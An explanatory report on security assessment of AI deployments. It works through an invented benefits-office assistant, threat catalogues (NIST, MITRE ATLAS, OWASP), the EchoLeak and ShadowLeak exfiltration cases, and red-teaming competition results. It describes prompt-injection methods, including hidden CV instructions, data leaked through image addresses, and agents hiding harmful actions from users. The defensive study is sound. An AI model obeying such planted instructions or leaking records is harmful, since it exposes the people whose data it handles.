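# Security assessment of AI deployments and how its requirements are written into regulation

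## What a security assessment of an AI deployment covers

A security assessment is a planned examination of whether a computer system resists attack and protects its data. It ends in a reasoned verdict on whether the system may run, and on what conditions. Organisations have long ordered such assessments for their networks, websites and databases. An assessor of an AI system still checks things like who can log in and which software is out of date. The assessor also has new questions to ask, because a machine learning system learns its behaviour from data rather than following rules a programmer wrote, and attackers have found ways to exploit this.

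### Model, system and deployment

A model is the part of an AI system that learned from data. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from the European standards body ETSI, defines it as a mathematical construct that turns input into a prediction. In a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, the prediction is the next fragment of text. An AI system is the working product built around the model, including the developer's standing instructions, the software that feeds in documents and acts on the replies, the filters and the user interface. A deployment is that system as one organisation has installed it, with the organisation's own data, permissions, connected tools and users. Usually one party, the provider, supplies the system under its own name, and another, the deployer, uses it in its own work. An organisation that builds an assistant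 for itself is both.

In this invented example, a city benefits office (the deployer) buys an assistant from a software company (the provider), which rents the underlying language model from a larger AI company. The assistant reads claimants' letters, looks up case records, drafts replies and can send email. A caseworker reviews drafts on the substance of a claim before they go out, but the assistant sends routine messages, such as a receipt or a request for a missing payslip, without review. Its login gives it access to every case record in the city because that was the quickest way to set it up.

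The city library might use the same model as the benefits office, but only to answer questions about its opening hours and leaflets, with no access to records or email. If someone finds wording that makes the model ignore its instructions, the worst result at the library is a wrong or embarrassing answer, while at the benefits office the same wording could put a stranger's income and medical history into an outgoing email. The damage depends on what the deployment lets the model reach. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C equates the potential harm with the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the system's tools.

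A provider's good test results for a model cover only part of the security of a product built on it. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that a flaw in a widely used model can affect every product that relies on it, while each product can add risks of its own, such as exposure of the data it handles. ETSI accordingly splits the testing between developers, who test what they release and pass on their findings, and the organisation that installs the system, which tests it again before it goes live.

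### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists classify harm by which of three properties of information it damages: confidentiality, integrity or availability. US federal law defines all three, and NIST's glossary entry *information security* reproduces the wording. Confidentiality means preserving authorised restrictions on access and disclosure, and the benefits office loses it when one claimant reads another's file. Integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction of information, which includes keeping it authentic. The office loses it if someone changes the bank account on a claim. Availability means timely and reliable access to information. If an assistant stalls for a week and letters pile up and payments run late, it fails on availability even if nobody stole anything.

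These definitions predate language models, and the meaning of integrity in particular has had to broaden. Vassilev and colleagues count it as an integrity violation when an attacker makes an AI system work against its purpose and for the attacker's, even if no stored record changes. For example, if a letter causes the assistant to report that all the documents are in order when two are missing, the caseworker decides wrongly although the file is intact. For generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or images, they add a fourth attacker's goal, misuse, which is getting round the limits that the system's owner has placed on what it may produce. A claimant who coaxes the office's assistant into writing a phishing message does not harm the office's records, but the office probably does not want to be associated with the message.

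### The main attacks on AI systems

Data poisoning is tampering with training data so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. For example, if the provider trains the assistant further on the office's old correspondence, a dishonest employee could plant letters in the archive in which an odd phrase always comes before a favourable summary. A claimant who later used the phrase would get a favourable summary. Poisoning can also happen far from the office. Some large training sets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and replace their content, as Vassilev and colleagues describe.

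Misleading inputs, which researchers call evasion attacks or adversarial examples, cause a model to make mistakes without changing the model itself. The alteration to the input can be too slight for a person to notice. The best-known cases come from image recognition, where researchers have altered stop signs so that software classifies them as speed limit signs. At the benefits office, an attacker could add a few specks to a scanned payslip so that the software reads 1,900 as 900.

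Prompt injection hides instructions in text that the system reads, so that the output follows the attacker's wishes instead of the owner's. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where a candidate adds invisible text telling it to ignore previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The attack works because a language model receives its owner's instructions and the document as one stretch of text and continues it with whatever is most likely to come next, with no internal separation between commands and content. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish direct injection, in which the user types the attack, from indirect injection, in which a third party plants it in a web page, email or file that the system will later read. Indirect injection matters more for the benefits office, since anyone in the city can send it a letter. A planted instruction can make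 the system leak data, falsify a summary or start a task so long that it stops answering.

Generative models tend to memorise some of their training data, and extraction attacks try to recover it. If the old correspondence was used in training, an outsider might type the opening of a standard debt letter and get back a real claimant's name and balance. The office's assistant can also reveal case records that it looks up while it works, sometimes in answer to a plain request. These records need not have been used in training, so removing personal data from the training set does not protect them.

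Model extraction, or theft of the model, means working out a model's design or parameters by sending it carefully chosen queries. The NIST catalogue reports that Carlini and colleagues recovered previously unknown internal dimensions of commercial language models this way. The loss falls mostly on the company that owns the model. A deployer has more reason to worry about someone extracting its own standing instructions to the model, which in the benefits office might include the signs that mark a claim for a fraud check. For certain models and datasets, a small fixed set of queries extracted more than 60 per cent of such instructions.

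Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the surrounding servers and networks to conventional cybersecurity. An assessor of a deployment must cover those attacks too, because an attacker can reach the same case records with a caseworker's stolen password as with a letter written to manipulate the AI system.

### What an AI assessment adds to a penetration test

In a penetration test, skilled people imitate attackers, with permission, to find out how far they can get. It is one technique among several. Radack (2008), in *Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, NIST's summary of its own guidance, lists three methods of assessment: testing, examination of documents and settings, and interviews. Radack writes that no single technique gives a complete picture. Penetration testers also work within limits of time, resources and skill, as NIST notes in its definition of the practice,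 reproduced in Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8 Mappings*. These points also apply to AI deployments. For example, an interview might reveal that the benefits office's caseworkers approve forty drafts an hour without reading them, which attacking the model would not show.

Assessors have to repeat attacks on a language model because the same input can produce different replies. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next fragments of text, and the software around it usually picks among them at random. Most conventional flaws, such as an administrator's page with no password, are either present or absent, and a tester who finds one can reproduce it on request. But a letter with a hidden instruction may fail nine times and work on the tenth, so one failed attempt is weak evidence of safety, and assessors need to count how often an attack succeeds. Even then, as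 Vassilev and colleagues warn, a test can miss what an attacker with more time, resources or luck would find.

The remedy changes as well. A penetration tester's report normally leads to a list of fixes, and many flaws can be fixed completely. David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which force the database to treat whatever the visitor typed as data. Prompt injection has no equivalent fix, and David C thinks it may never have one, because the model draws no line between data and instructions. Developers can train models to prioritise the owner's instructions, label outside text as untrusted, or screen for known attacks, and all of these lower the odds of a successful attack to some degree. Screening for particular phrases is the weakest, because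 an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

The argument is about how today's language models work, and research on defences is active, so "never" may prove too strong, but it is still the safer planning assumption. An assessor who finds a successful injection should expect to recommend removing a permission or adding a check outside the model, and then to describe the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after protective measures are in place. David C advises that if an organisation cannot tolerate that risk, the task may not be a good use for a language model. ETSI expects AI systems to carry more residual risk than conventional systems, even after controls.

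The assessment also covers the supplier. The benefits office rents access to a model that the AI company can replace overnight with a version that resists last month's attacks but is vulnerable to new ones. ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update as a new model and test it again, and that they help customers prepare, for instance with early access and numbered versions. Both provisions use "should", which marks a recommendation in the standard, rather than "shall", which marks a requirement. An office that wants advance notice of a new model is therefore safer requiring it in the contract.

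### From principle to verdict

A security assessment proceeds in steps from a value such as confidentiality to a decision on whether to switch the assistant on, and it is only as good as its weakest step. A principle is a value to protect. A requirement restates the principle as a claim that can be found true or false of this deployment. A test is a procedure for checking that claim against an acceptance criterion, which is the result that counts as a pass and is fixed in advance. Evidence is a record of what happened, detailed enough for another person to check. The verdict is the reasoned decision that follows.

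Standards writers do not always distinguish the first two. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report from two other European standards bodies, defines a specified requirement as any stated need or expectation, "detailed or general". (Conformity assessment, which has its own procedures in EU law, is the demonstration that a product or organisation meets such requirements.) By that definition "keep claimants' data confidential" is a requirement, but nobody can test it as written, which is the reason for treating it as a principle and asking for something more specific.

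At the benefits office, the principle is confidentiality. The requirement is that the assistant sends no information from one claimant's record to anyone else. For the test, the assessors set up a copy of the system with made-up records and write twenty letters, each with a hidden instruction to fetch another person's file and email it to the sender. They run each letter through the system ten times. The acceptance criterion is that the assistant sends no such email. The evidence is the letters, the model version, the permission settings, and the logs of every record opened and every message sent. Three of the 200 attempts succeed, so the verdict is that the assistant may not run in this form.

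The office follows a rule that David C quotes with approval: while a model processes text from some party, it should have no more privileges than that party has. The office changes its software so that, while the assistant handles a letter, it can open only the record of the claimant who sent it. The model is as easy to fool as before, but it can no longer disclose another claimant's record. The office also allows email only to the address on a claimant's file. That rule alone would not stop this attack, because the attacker is a claimant with an address on file, but it helps against letters that a fraudster sends in someone else's name. The assessors then repeat the test, since the first verdict applied to the old configuration.

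ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) contains a similar chain for an invented assistant that summarises customers' support tickets and drafts replies. It starts from EU data protection law and the EU's AI Act, which lead to the requirement that no readable personal data appear in answers or logs. Software scans the outputs weekly and whenever a new version goes live, and the criterion is a leak rate of at most 0.5 per cent. The sample report records a pass at 0.3 per cent. The criterion is not zero because detection tools raise false alarms, which is a fair reason. Still, a rate of 0.3 per cent means that thirty of every 10,000 outputs or log entries contain something that the scanner took for personal data, and it excludes any personal data the scanner missed.

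That measure suits accidental leaks in everyday traffic. It would be a poor guide to the benefits office's problem, where someone writes the letter to cause the leak and may need to succeed only once. Even in tests that imitate attackers, a pass can mean only that the test found no vulnerability. An ETSI document on security testing defines a passed test case this way, according to its abstract in a list kept by KIOS, a research centre at the University of Cyprus.

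## Setting the boundary and listing the threats

The benefits office could test its twenty letters only because somebody had already worked out that a letter could be a route to the case records. That earlier work, threat modelling, produces a threat model, which is a written account of what the office has to protect, from whom, and by which routes an attacker could get at it. Assessors will probably never test a route they leave out. The threat model below describes the assistant as first installed, before the restrictions that followed the failed test.

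### Inventory, data flows and permissions

The assessors begin with an inventory of models, data, prompts, tools and suppliers. The benefits office has two models, the rented language model and a smaller one that turns scanned pages into text. The data include the letters, the case records, the system's logs and the old correspondence if the provider trained on it. The prompts are the standing instructions to the language model. The tools look up records and send email. The suppliers are the software company, the AI company behind it and the firm that hosts the office's email. Each entry needs a version or date and the name of whoever can change it.

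The boundary separates what the assessors will examine from what they will take on trust. The office cannot inspect the AI company's data centres, so these fall outside the boundary, and the assessors record what the office relies on instead, such as a contract clause. Anything outside the boundary stays in the inventory, because an attacker may still get in through it.

Next the assessors draw a diagram of how data moves. A letter arrives, and software extracts its text and sends it to the language model with the standing instructions and the claimant's record. The model returns either a draft, which appears on a caseworker's screen, or a request to use a tool, which the software carries out. Copies go to the logs. On the diagram the assessors mark where private data sits, where text written by outsiders comes in, and every point at which anything can leave. Some exits are easier to miss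 than email. For example, a program that loads a picture from somebody else's server also sends out the address it requests.

For each tool, the assessors then list what the assistant can do beyond what its task requires. The assistant needs one claimant's record at a time, but its login opens every record in the city. It needs to write only to claimants, but it can write to any address. Most of the serious threats to the office come from these two excess permissions.

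### Attackers and their routes

For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues distinguish four capabilities an attacker may have. Query access means sending prompts to the system. Resource control means changing documents or web pages that the system will read. Training data control means tampering with the data the model learns from, and model control means tampering with the model itself.

At the benefits office, only caseworkers have query access. Anyone in the city who can write a letter has resource control, because the text of the letter reaches the model. If the provider trains on the archive, an employee who can edit it has training data control. The two companies control the model, and so would anyone who broke into them.

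Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system, and they can learn more with each attempt. The sender can learn a little about how the assistant handled a letter from the office's automatic receipt. David C therefore expects attackers to need several attempts, and recommends logging failed requests to use tools, which may expose an attack while the attacker is still refining it.

A route follows the arrows of the drawing from an attacker to something worth protecting. It helps to write each route as a sentence with a person, an entry point and a result. Testers can work with "a stranger writes a letter that makes the assistant email out another claimant's record", but "data leakage" is too vague to test. The assessors then rank the routes by how bad the result would be and how easily an attacker could cause it. The ease is only an estimate at this stage, since nobody has measured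 how often the attacks succeed.

### The threat catalogues

Assessors check their list of threats against published catalogues, which contain attacks they may not have thought of. The catalogues overlap heavily but suit different steps of the assessment.

The NIST taxonomy (Vassilev et al.) is most useful for naming attackers, because it sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life when they happen. It leaves out conventional attacks such as stolen passwords, so assessors need another source for those.

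MITRE ATLAS sets out the stages of an attack from beginning to end. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. ATLAS is a table whose columns are tactics, the attacker's goals at each stage, with the techniques for achieving each goal listed underneath. It had 16 tactics and 101 techniques in August 2026, according to *What is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the security company Expel. Fourteen of the tactics come from ATT&CK, according to a guide of the same name from CyberDefenders, a training site for security analysts. The other two cover gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it.

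The same guide suggests going through the tactics one by one and asking what an attacker could do with the access this system exposes. The May 2026 release of ATLAS also has 57 case studies. In one, Microsoft's testers attacked an internal model that approved requests for computing resources. They queried it until they could build a working copy, searched the copy for inputs it mishandled, and used those inputs to get the real model to approve requests it should have refused. Case studies like this prove that an attack is possible, but some of them are exercises, so their number is weak evidence of how often criminals do the same.

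ATLAS changes quickly. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports a move to monthly releases, more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from one project, and a filter that separates emerging techniques from mature ones. A threat model that cites ATLAS should therefore state which release it uses.

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation that publishes short ranked lists of risks, mainly for developers. Its current list for applications built on language models dates from August 2026. Prompt injection ranks first, as SC Media reports, followed by sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency and supply chain risks. Data and model poisoning is fifth, followed by unbounded consumption, misinformation and the exposure of hidden context. Weaknesses in vectors and embeddings are ninth,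 and improper output handling is last.

Excessive agency means giving a system more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs, as the office did with the login. Unbounded consumption is uncontrolled use that runs up costs or stops the service. Hidden context is text the model receives but users are not meant to see, such as standing instructions. OWASP advises developers to assume outsiders will discover it and to keep passwords out of it. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text so that software can search for related passages. If several customers share such a search system, one may be able to infer what another's documents contain.

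OWASP has a separate list for agents, which are AI systems that choose and carry out actions with tools. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced the list in December 2025 and matched most of the ten entries with a real incident. Some entries restate risks from the language model list in terms of actions, such as an attacker redirecting an agent's goal. Others are new, including tampering with an agent's stored memory so that the agent behaves differently long afterwards, forging messages between agents, and using polished explanations to persuade a person to approve something harmful. The last of these risks matters to an office whose caseworkers approve forty drafts an hour.

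OWASP's rankings need careful interpretation. For its latest language model list, OWASP (2026) compared practitioners' judgement with thousands of incidents, and the two disagreed on prompt injection. Practitioners put it first, but on incident counts alone it would not have made the top ten, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports. OWASP attributes the gap to security teams working hard to stop injections, so that few successful ones reach a public database. That is plausible, and successful injections can also go unnoticed, but the incident data are equally compatible with practitioners overrating the threat. The ranking covers language model applications in general, so the order can differ for a particular deployment. At the library from the previous section, which has no private data and no tools, misinformation would rank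 well above injection.

The same attack can have several names. A letter that makes the benefits assistant email out a stranger's file is an indirect prompt injection that compromises privacy in the NIST taxonomy. On OWASP's language model list it involves prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, and on the agent list it is goal hijacking. The numbering also changes between editions, so sixth place on the language model list was sensitive information disclosure in 2023, excessive agency in 2025 and unbounded consumption in 2026. Assessors do better to describe the route in their own words, then add the catalogue's label and edition. The draft cybersecurity standard for the EU's AI Act will add another list of threats to match.

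### Why prompt injection is hard to close

The model receives the owner's instructions and a stranger's letter as one sequence of text. Training can make the model favour the instructions, but the letter must still affect what it writes, or the assistant could not summarise it.

David C therefore prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. For example, a claimant who cannot open a neighbour's file could write to the assistant, which can, and trick it into sharing the contents. Developers can usually fix this flaw in conventional software, but David C argues that a language model will remain confusable, so ordinary software has to limit what the model's output can trigger.

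The sources disagree about the comparison with SQL injection. Vassilev and colleagues say the mixing of data and instructions is a flaw similar to the one behind SQL injection. David C considers the comparison dangerous because it leads developers to expect an equally complete fix. The dispute is mostly about emphasis, since both recommend designing systems on the assumption that injections will sometimes succeed, as does OWASP. Vassilev and colleagues mention designs that use several models with different permissions. At the benefits office, one model could read the letter and fill in a form with fixed fields, such as the date and document type, while a second model with access to records saw only the form. A malicious letter could still put a false date on the form, but the form would have no field for a command.

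Sources disagree about how much it helps to mark outside text as untrusted. In *EchoLeak*, a study of an attack on a Microsoft product, Reddy and Gujral (2025) argue that a hard separation between trusted and untrusted content could have blocked the attack. They suggest putting labels around outside text and telling the model not to follow commands inside them. David C accepts that labels make injection harder but not that they create a boundary. David C has the better argument, because the labels are just more text in the same sequence as the text they mark. Reddy and Gujral also propose a stronger rule, never combining outside emails with internal documents in one prompt, which software can enforce whatever the model does.

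### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions from their email and files. In January 2025 researchers at the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could get private data out of it by sending an employee one email, and they told Microsoft privately. They called the vulnerability EchoLeak. The attacker needed no account and no access to Copilot.

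The email contained instructions disguised as ordinary business text. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material to answer it. Following the instructions, Copilot put sensitive details from that material into the web address of an image in its reply. When the employee's program tried to display the image, it requested that address, which sent the details to the attacker's server without the employee having to click on anything.

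EchoLeak combined private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. Each was there for a good reason: Copilot is useful because it can read the employee's files, email comes from outside, and most programs display images. Microsoft's filter for detecting injections missed the email because of its innocent wording, and a second filter, for outside links, missed the link because of how the address was written. A third safeguard allowed images only from approved addresses, but one of the approved Microsoft services would itself fetch pages from elsewhere. Removing the private data, the outside text or the way to send data out would have stopped the attack even if the model had been fully deceived.

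Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it in June, with no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of a prompt injection that took data out of an AI product in real use. That is true only in a narrow sense, because *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product, reported in February 2024 and fixed that July, in which an email made Copilot collect information from the inbox and hide it in a link. The user had to click that link for the attack to work, which EchoLeak did not require.

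The severity scores for EchoLeak show how much judgement goes into a ranking. Microsoft scored it 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 (high), as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes. Both agreed that the attacker needed no privileges and no action from the user. Assessors should write the reason beside each rank so that readers who disagree can see where they differ.

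### The benefits office's threats

The same elements are even closer together on the benefits office's drawing. The private data is every case record in the city, and the untrusted text is the daily post. The outward channel is email, which the assistant can send by itself, unlike Copilot in the EchoLeak case. The office might also have overlooked a route that EchoLeak exposed. If the caseworker's screen loads outside images, a draft could leak data as soon as it appears, before the caseworker has approved or rejected it.

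| Rank | Threat | Harm to | Reason for the rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A stranger's letter makes the assistant email out another claimant's record | Confidentiality | Anyone can write, the login opens every record, and routine emails go out unreviewed |
| 2 | A claimant's letter makes the assistant misreport what is in the file | Integrity | Claimants have money at stake, and a hurried caseworker may read only the summary |
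| 3 | Somebody logs in with a caseworker's stolen password | Confidentiality, integrity | The damage could be as great as from the top threat, but the office already guards its logins |
| 4 | A draft includes an outside image whose address contains details from a record, and the caseworker's screen loads it | Confidentiality | The attack works only if the screen loads outside content, which the office has yet to check |
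| 5 | A new version of the model follows planted instructions that the old one ignored | All three properties | The AI company will certainly update the model, but nobody can tell the effect in advance |
| 6 | The assistant reveals the signs that mark a claim for a fraud check | Confidentiality | Dishonest claimants would benefit, but no claimant's data would get out |
| 7 | A letter starts a task so long that the assistant stops answering | Availability | Caseworkers can reply by hand for a few days |
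| 8 | Planted letters in the archive alter the model's behaviour, or the model repeats personal data from the archive | Integrity, confidentiality | The threat disappears if the provider does not train on the archive, and moves up if it does |

The assessors leave payslips with specks added to make the software misread them off the threat list. A claimant who wants to show a lower income can forge a payslip more easily, and the office needs to check for forgeries anyway. The assessors record this reason so that the omission doesn't look like an oversight.

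Several threats in the table depend on the same weakness, and assessors can look for such shared weaknesses. MITRE (2026) did so for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, by mapping patterns of attack to ATLAS and identifying the techniques that attackers relied on. At the benefits office the shared weakness is the login. Once the office limits the assistant to the record of the claimant who sent the letter, neither an email nor an image can reveal anybody else's record. The misreported file then becomes the most serious threat, since a claimant who wants a false summary needs access only to their own claim. It needs a different remedy, such as ordinary software that lists the documents that have arrived, so that the caseworker does not depend on the model for that fact.

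### Where scoping goes wrong

A common mistake is to test the model alone. If the assessors sent their manipulated letters straight to the AI company's model, without the office's software around it, they would learn how often the model follows planted instructions. But they would see no leaked records, because the model on its own has no records or email. They also couldn't tell how much harm one failure in a hundred would do, since that depends on what the assistant can access. In EchoLeak, two of the bypassed safeguards and the route by which data could leave were in the software around the model, so a test of the model alone would have missed them.

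Connected tools are easy to forget, especially those that staff add later. If a caseworker connects the assistant to a shared calendar that outsiders can edit, untrusted text can enter by a route that is missing from the office's drawing. A drawing that stops at the organisation's own network can also miss an exit. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, a 2025 flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research, a feature that searches the web and writes reports. When a user had connected it to a Gmail inbox, hidden instructions in an email could make it find private messages and visit an attacker's web address with their contents included in it. The request came from the AI service's own servers, so it might never appear in the user's browser or in an employer's monitoring. There was no evidence of victims, and the flaw was fixed in August 2025.

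Assessors also go wrong by treating the supplier's product as fixed. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an evaluation describes a model at one moment, and that its results may change with new attacks or further training. Suppliers can introduce or repair faults without notice. A company that assessed Copilot in April 2025 would have examined a product with a serious vulnerability, and by June it would have been using a repaired version without having installed anything. Assessors should therefore list the supplier's updates as a separate threat in the threat model, and record which version they examined and how the office will learn of a new one. If the supplier will not announce changes, they should record that too, because the office will have to look for changes itself.

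## Testing resistance to attack and counting the results

The benefits office's threat table ranks each route partly by how easily an attacker could use it, which so far is a guess. Testing replaces the guess with an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach a goal the assessors defined in advance. The rate depends on who attacks, what they count as success and how often they try, so two careful teams can test the same assistant and report very different figures.

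### Four ways to attack a system

In red teaming, people or programs test a system by acting as attackers, with permission. It complements an ordinary penetration test, which covers the conventional parts of the deployment. At the benefits office, a penetration tester can find out in a day or two whether a stolen password is enough to log in and whether the caseworker's screen loads outside images. Penetration testing is poor at finding behaviour that appears once in thirty tries.

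A program can test a system by sending it a fixed set of known attack prompts. This costs little, and assessors can repeat the test after every update and compare the results. But the test can't find attacks outside the set, and developers may already have trained their models on the public sets. The prompts may also look nothing like what the deployment receives. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two public sets with 9,089 real questions to chatbots and found that the prompts in the sets resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real questions. Kaur concedes that real attacks might be closer to the public sets than ordinary questions are, but knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check against.

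An automated attacker is a program, often another language model, that tries an attack, reads the response and revises its attempt. It can try thousands of variations overnight, and the cost of the search is a measure of the target's resistance. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), an announcement from a US non-profit, describes a search for universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak gets around the limits on what a model may produce, and FAR.AI calls it universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons. The testers tried 1,000 random combinations of publicly documented techniques and another 500 made with expert guidance. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, while about $14,200 of searching found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or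 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the search used only known techniques, a new one might still work on those two models.

Human red teamers can use what they know about people and organisations. For example, one might notice that the office's caseworkers read only the first line of a summary, and aim the attack there. But red teamers are expensive, their skill varies, and another team can't repeat exactly what they did.

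| Method | Finds | Misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | Weak logins, outdated software, open routes out of the network | Faults that appear only some of the time | Days of a specialist's time |
| Fixed set of attack prompts | Known attacks, and old faults that an update has reopened | Anything new or specific to the office | Little, once somebody has collected the prompts |
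| Automated attacker | Variations that nobody would have the patience to try | Attacks that its designers gave it no means of building | Computing time and tuning |
| Human red team | Attacks that exploit the office's own habits and rules | Rare faults, because people make fewer attempts | Skilled labour |

An office with a small budget can run the cheap tests on everything and reserve human red teamers for the attack routes at the top of its threat table.

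### Attackers who adapt

Passing a fixed test is weak evidence that a defence works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, typically after testing against old lists of attacks or general-purpose automated attacks not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues let attackers know the defence and adapt to it. Their automated attackers proposed attacks, scored the responses and revised the most successful attacks, and more than 500 people competed online to break defences. The attackers got past most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time.

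Two of the defences are relevant to whether marking outside text as untrusted helps. One marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay special attention to it, and the other repeats the user's request after the outside text. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1 per cent of the time, but an automated search that adapted to the defences succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. This supports David C's view that labels make injection harder but don't create a boundary.

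Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. A claimant who wants a false summary will not usually have those resources, but one capable attacker can publish a working letter that others can copy. The office should therefore tell its red teamers how its defences work, and let them attack again after each fix instead of only rerunning the old list of attacks.

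Attackers can also spread an attack over several messages. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that Cisco tested 15 commercial models with both single messages and longer exchanges. About 18 per cent of single-message attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded, compared with 73 per cent of longer ones. The success rate for Anthropic's Claude models rose from the low single digits to between 11 and 16 per cent. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did worse than many models on single messages but had the lowest rate on longer exchanges, about 8 per cent, so a buyer who looked only at single-message scores could choose the wrong model. Turning on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast roughly halved its 88 per cent rate.

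### The public competitions

In spring 2025 the AI security company Gray Swan ran what was then the largest public red-teaming competition for AI agents. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and several AI companies sponsored it, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results. Nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, such as a medical clerk with access to patients' records. Each agent had written rules and simulated tools, and participants tried to make it break a particular rule without knowing which model they faced. They could type to the agent directly or plant text in material it would read. AI systems judged the entries first, and human experts were available to settle appeals. The organisers offered $171,800 in prizes, rewarding both the number of successful attacks and speed.

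Participants made about 1.8 million attempts in a month and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Every model failed repeatedly on every kind of violation they targeted. Planted text worked 27.1 per cent of the time on average, against 5.7 per cent for direct messages, so an office whose attackers send letters is more exposed. The organisers then picked 4,700 strong attacks and ran them against 19 models, including some that had not taken part. With one try per rule, the attacks broke 20 to 60 per cent of the rules, depending on the model, and with ten tries they broke nearly all of them on most models. Because these attacks had already worked somewhere, the figures overstate what an average attacker would achieve, but they are a fair guide to what happens once good attacks circulate.

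*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a later competition that covered only planted text. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attackers had the unusual advantage of seeing the conversation so far and knowing exactly which action they had to trigger, but each attack had to work in a single turn.

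Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on each of the others between 44 and 81 per cent of the time. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5. An assessor who buys a fixed set of attacks should ask which models they came from, because attacks collected from weak models will make a strong one look unbreakable.

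### Defining a success and choosing what to count

With the login restricted, the most serious threat to the benefits office is a letter that makes the assistant misreport what is in a claimant's file. The assessors write forty letters from made-up claimants, each with a hidden instruction meant to make the assistant report that a missing document has arrived, and run each letter ten times. They count an attempt as a success if the summary on the caseworker's screen lists the document as received. They also need to decide beforehand how to count awkward cases, such as a summary that says the claimant "reports enclosing" a payslip, because once they have seen the results they will be tempted to choose whichever answer suits them.

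A small change in the definition of a successful attack can halve the measured success rate. For most attacks, Dziemian and colleagues counted a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply hid this from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, and its reply hid the action in roughly half of those, which gives the published 8.5 per cent. That definition suits a study of hidden attacks. An office that wants to know how often somebody's data would leak should use the 16 per cent, because the data has leaked even if the user finds out.

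The choice of unit matters just as much. In the 2026 competition, participants could try out an attack several times before submitting it for judging. Successful attacks made up 3.2 per cent of all attempts and 12.8 per cent of submissions. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5 per cent of attempts, but somebody succeeded against it in 13 of the 37 scenarios, or 35 per cent. The rate per attempt helps the office estimate how many attacks will get through in a year, while the rate per scenario is closer to the chance that a determined person finds some way in.

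Comparing attack success rates measured in different units can mislead. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a paper that reported 89 per cent for its own jailbreak and 31 per cent for an older one, but had given its own method 392 attempts per request and the older method one. A request that works once in a hundred tries will work at least once in 392 tries 98 per cent of the time, so the higher rate may be due more to the extra attempts than to a better method. Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated plain harmful requests up to fifty times against Llama 2, an old model from Meta, with its randomness setting raised. At least one reply counted as a success for 83 per cent of the requests. Another study had reported 88 per cent for the best of 17 jailbreaks, although the two studies used different judges.

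### Checking the judge

Assessors need a way to decide whether each attempted attack succeeded. Ordinary software can check whether an email left the system or which record the assistant opened, and assessors should use it wherever they can. Judging whether a summary is misleading takes a person or a language model, and both make mistakes.

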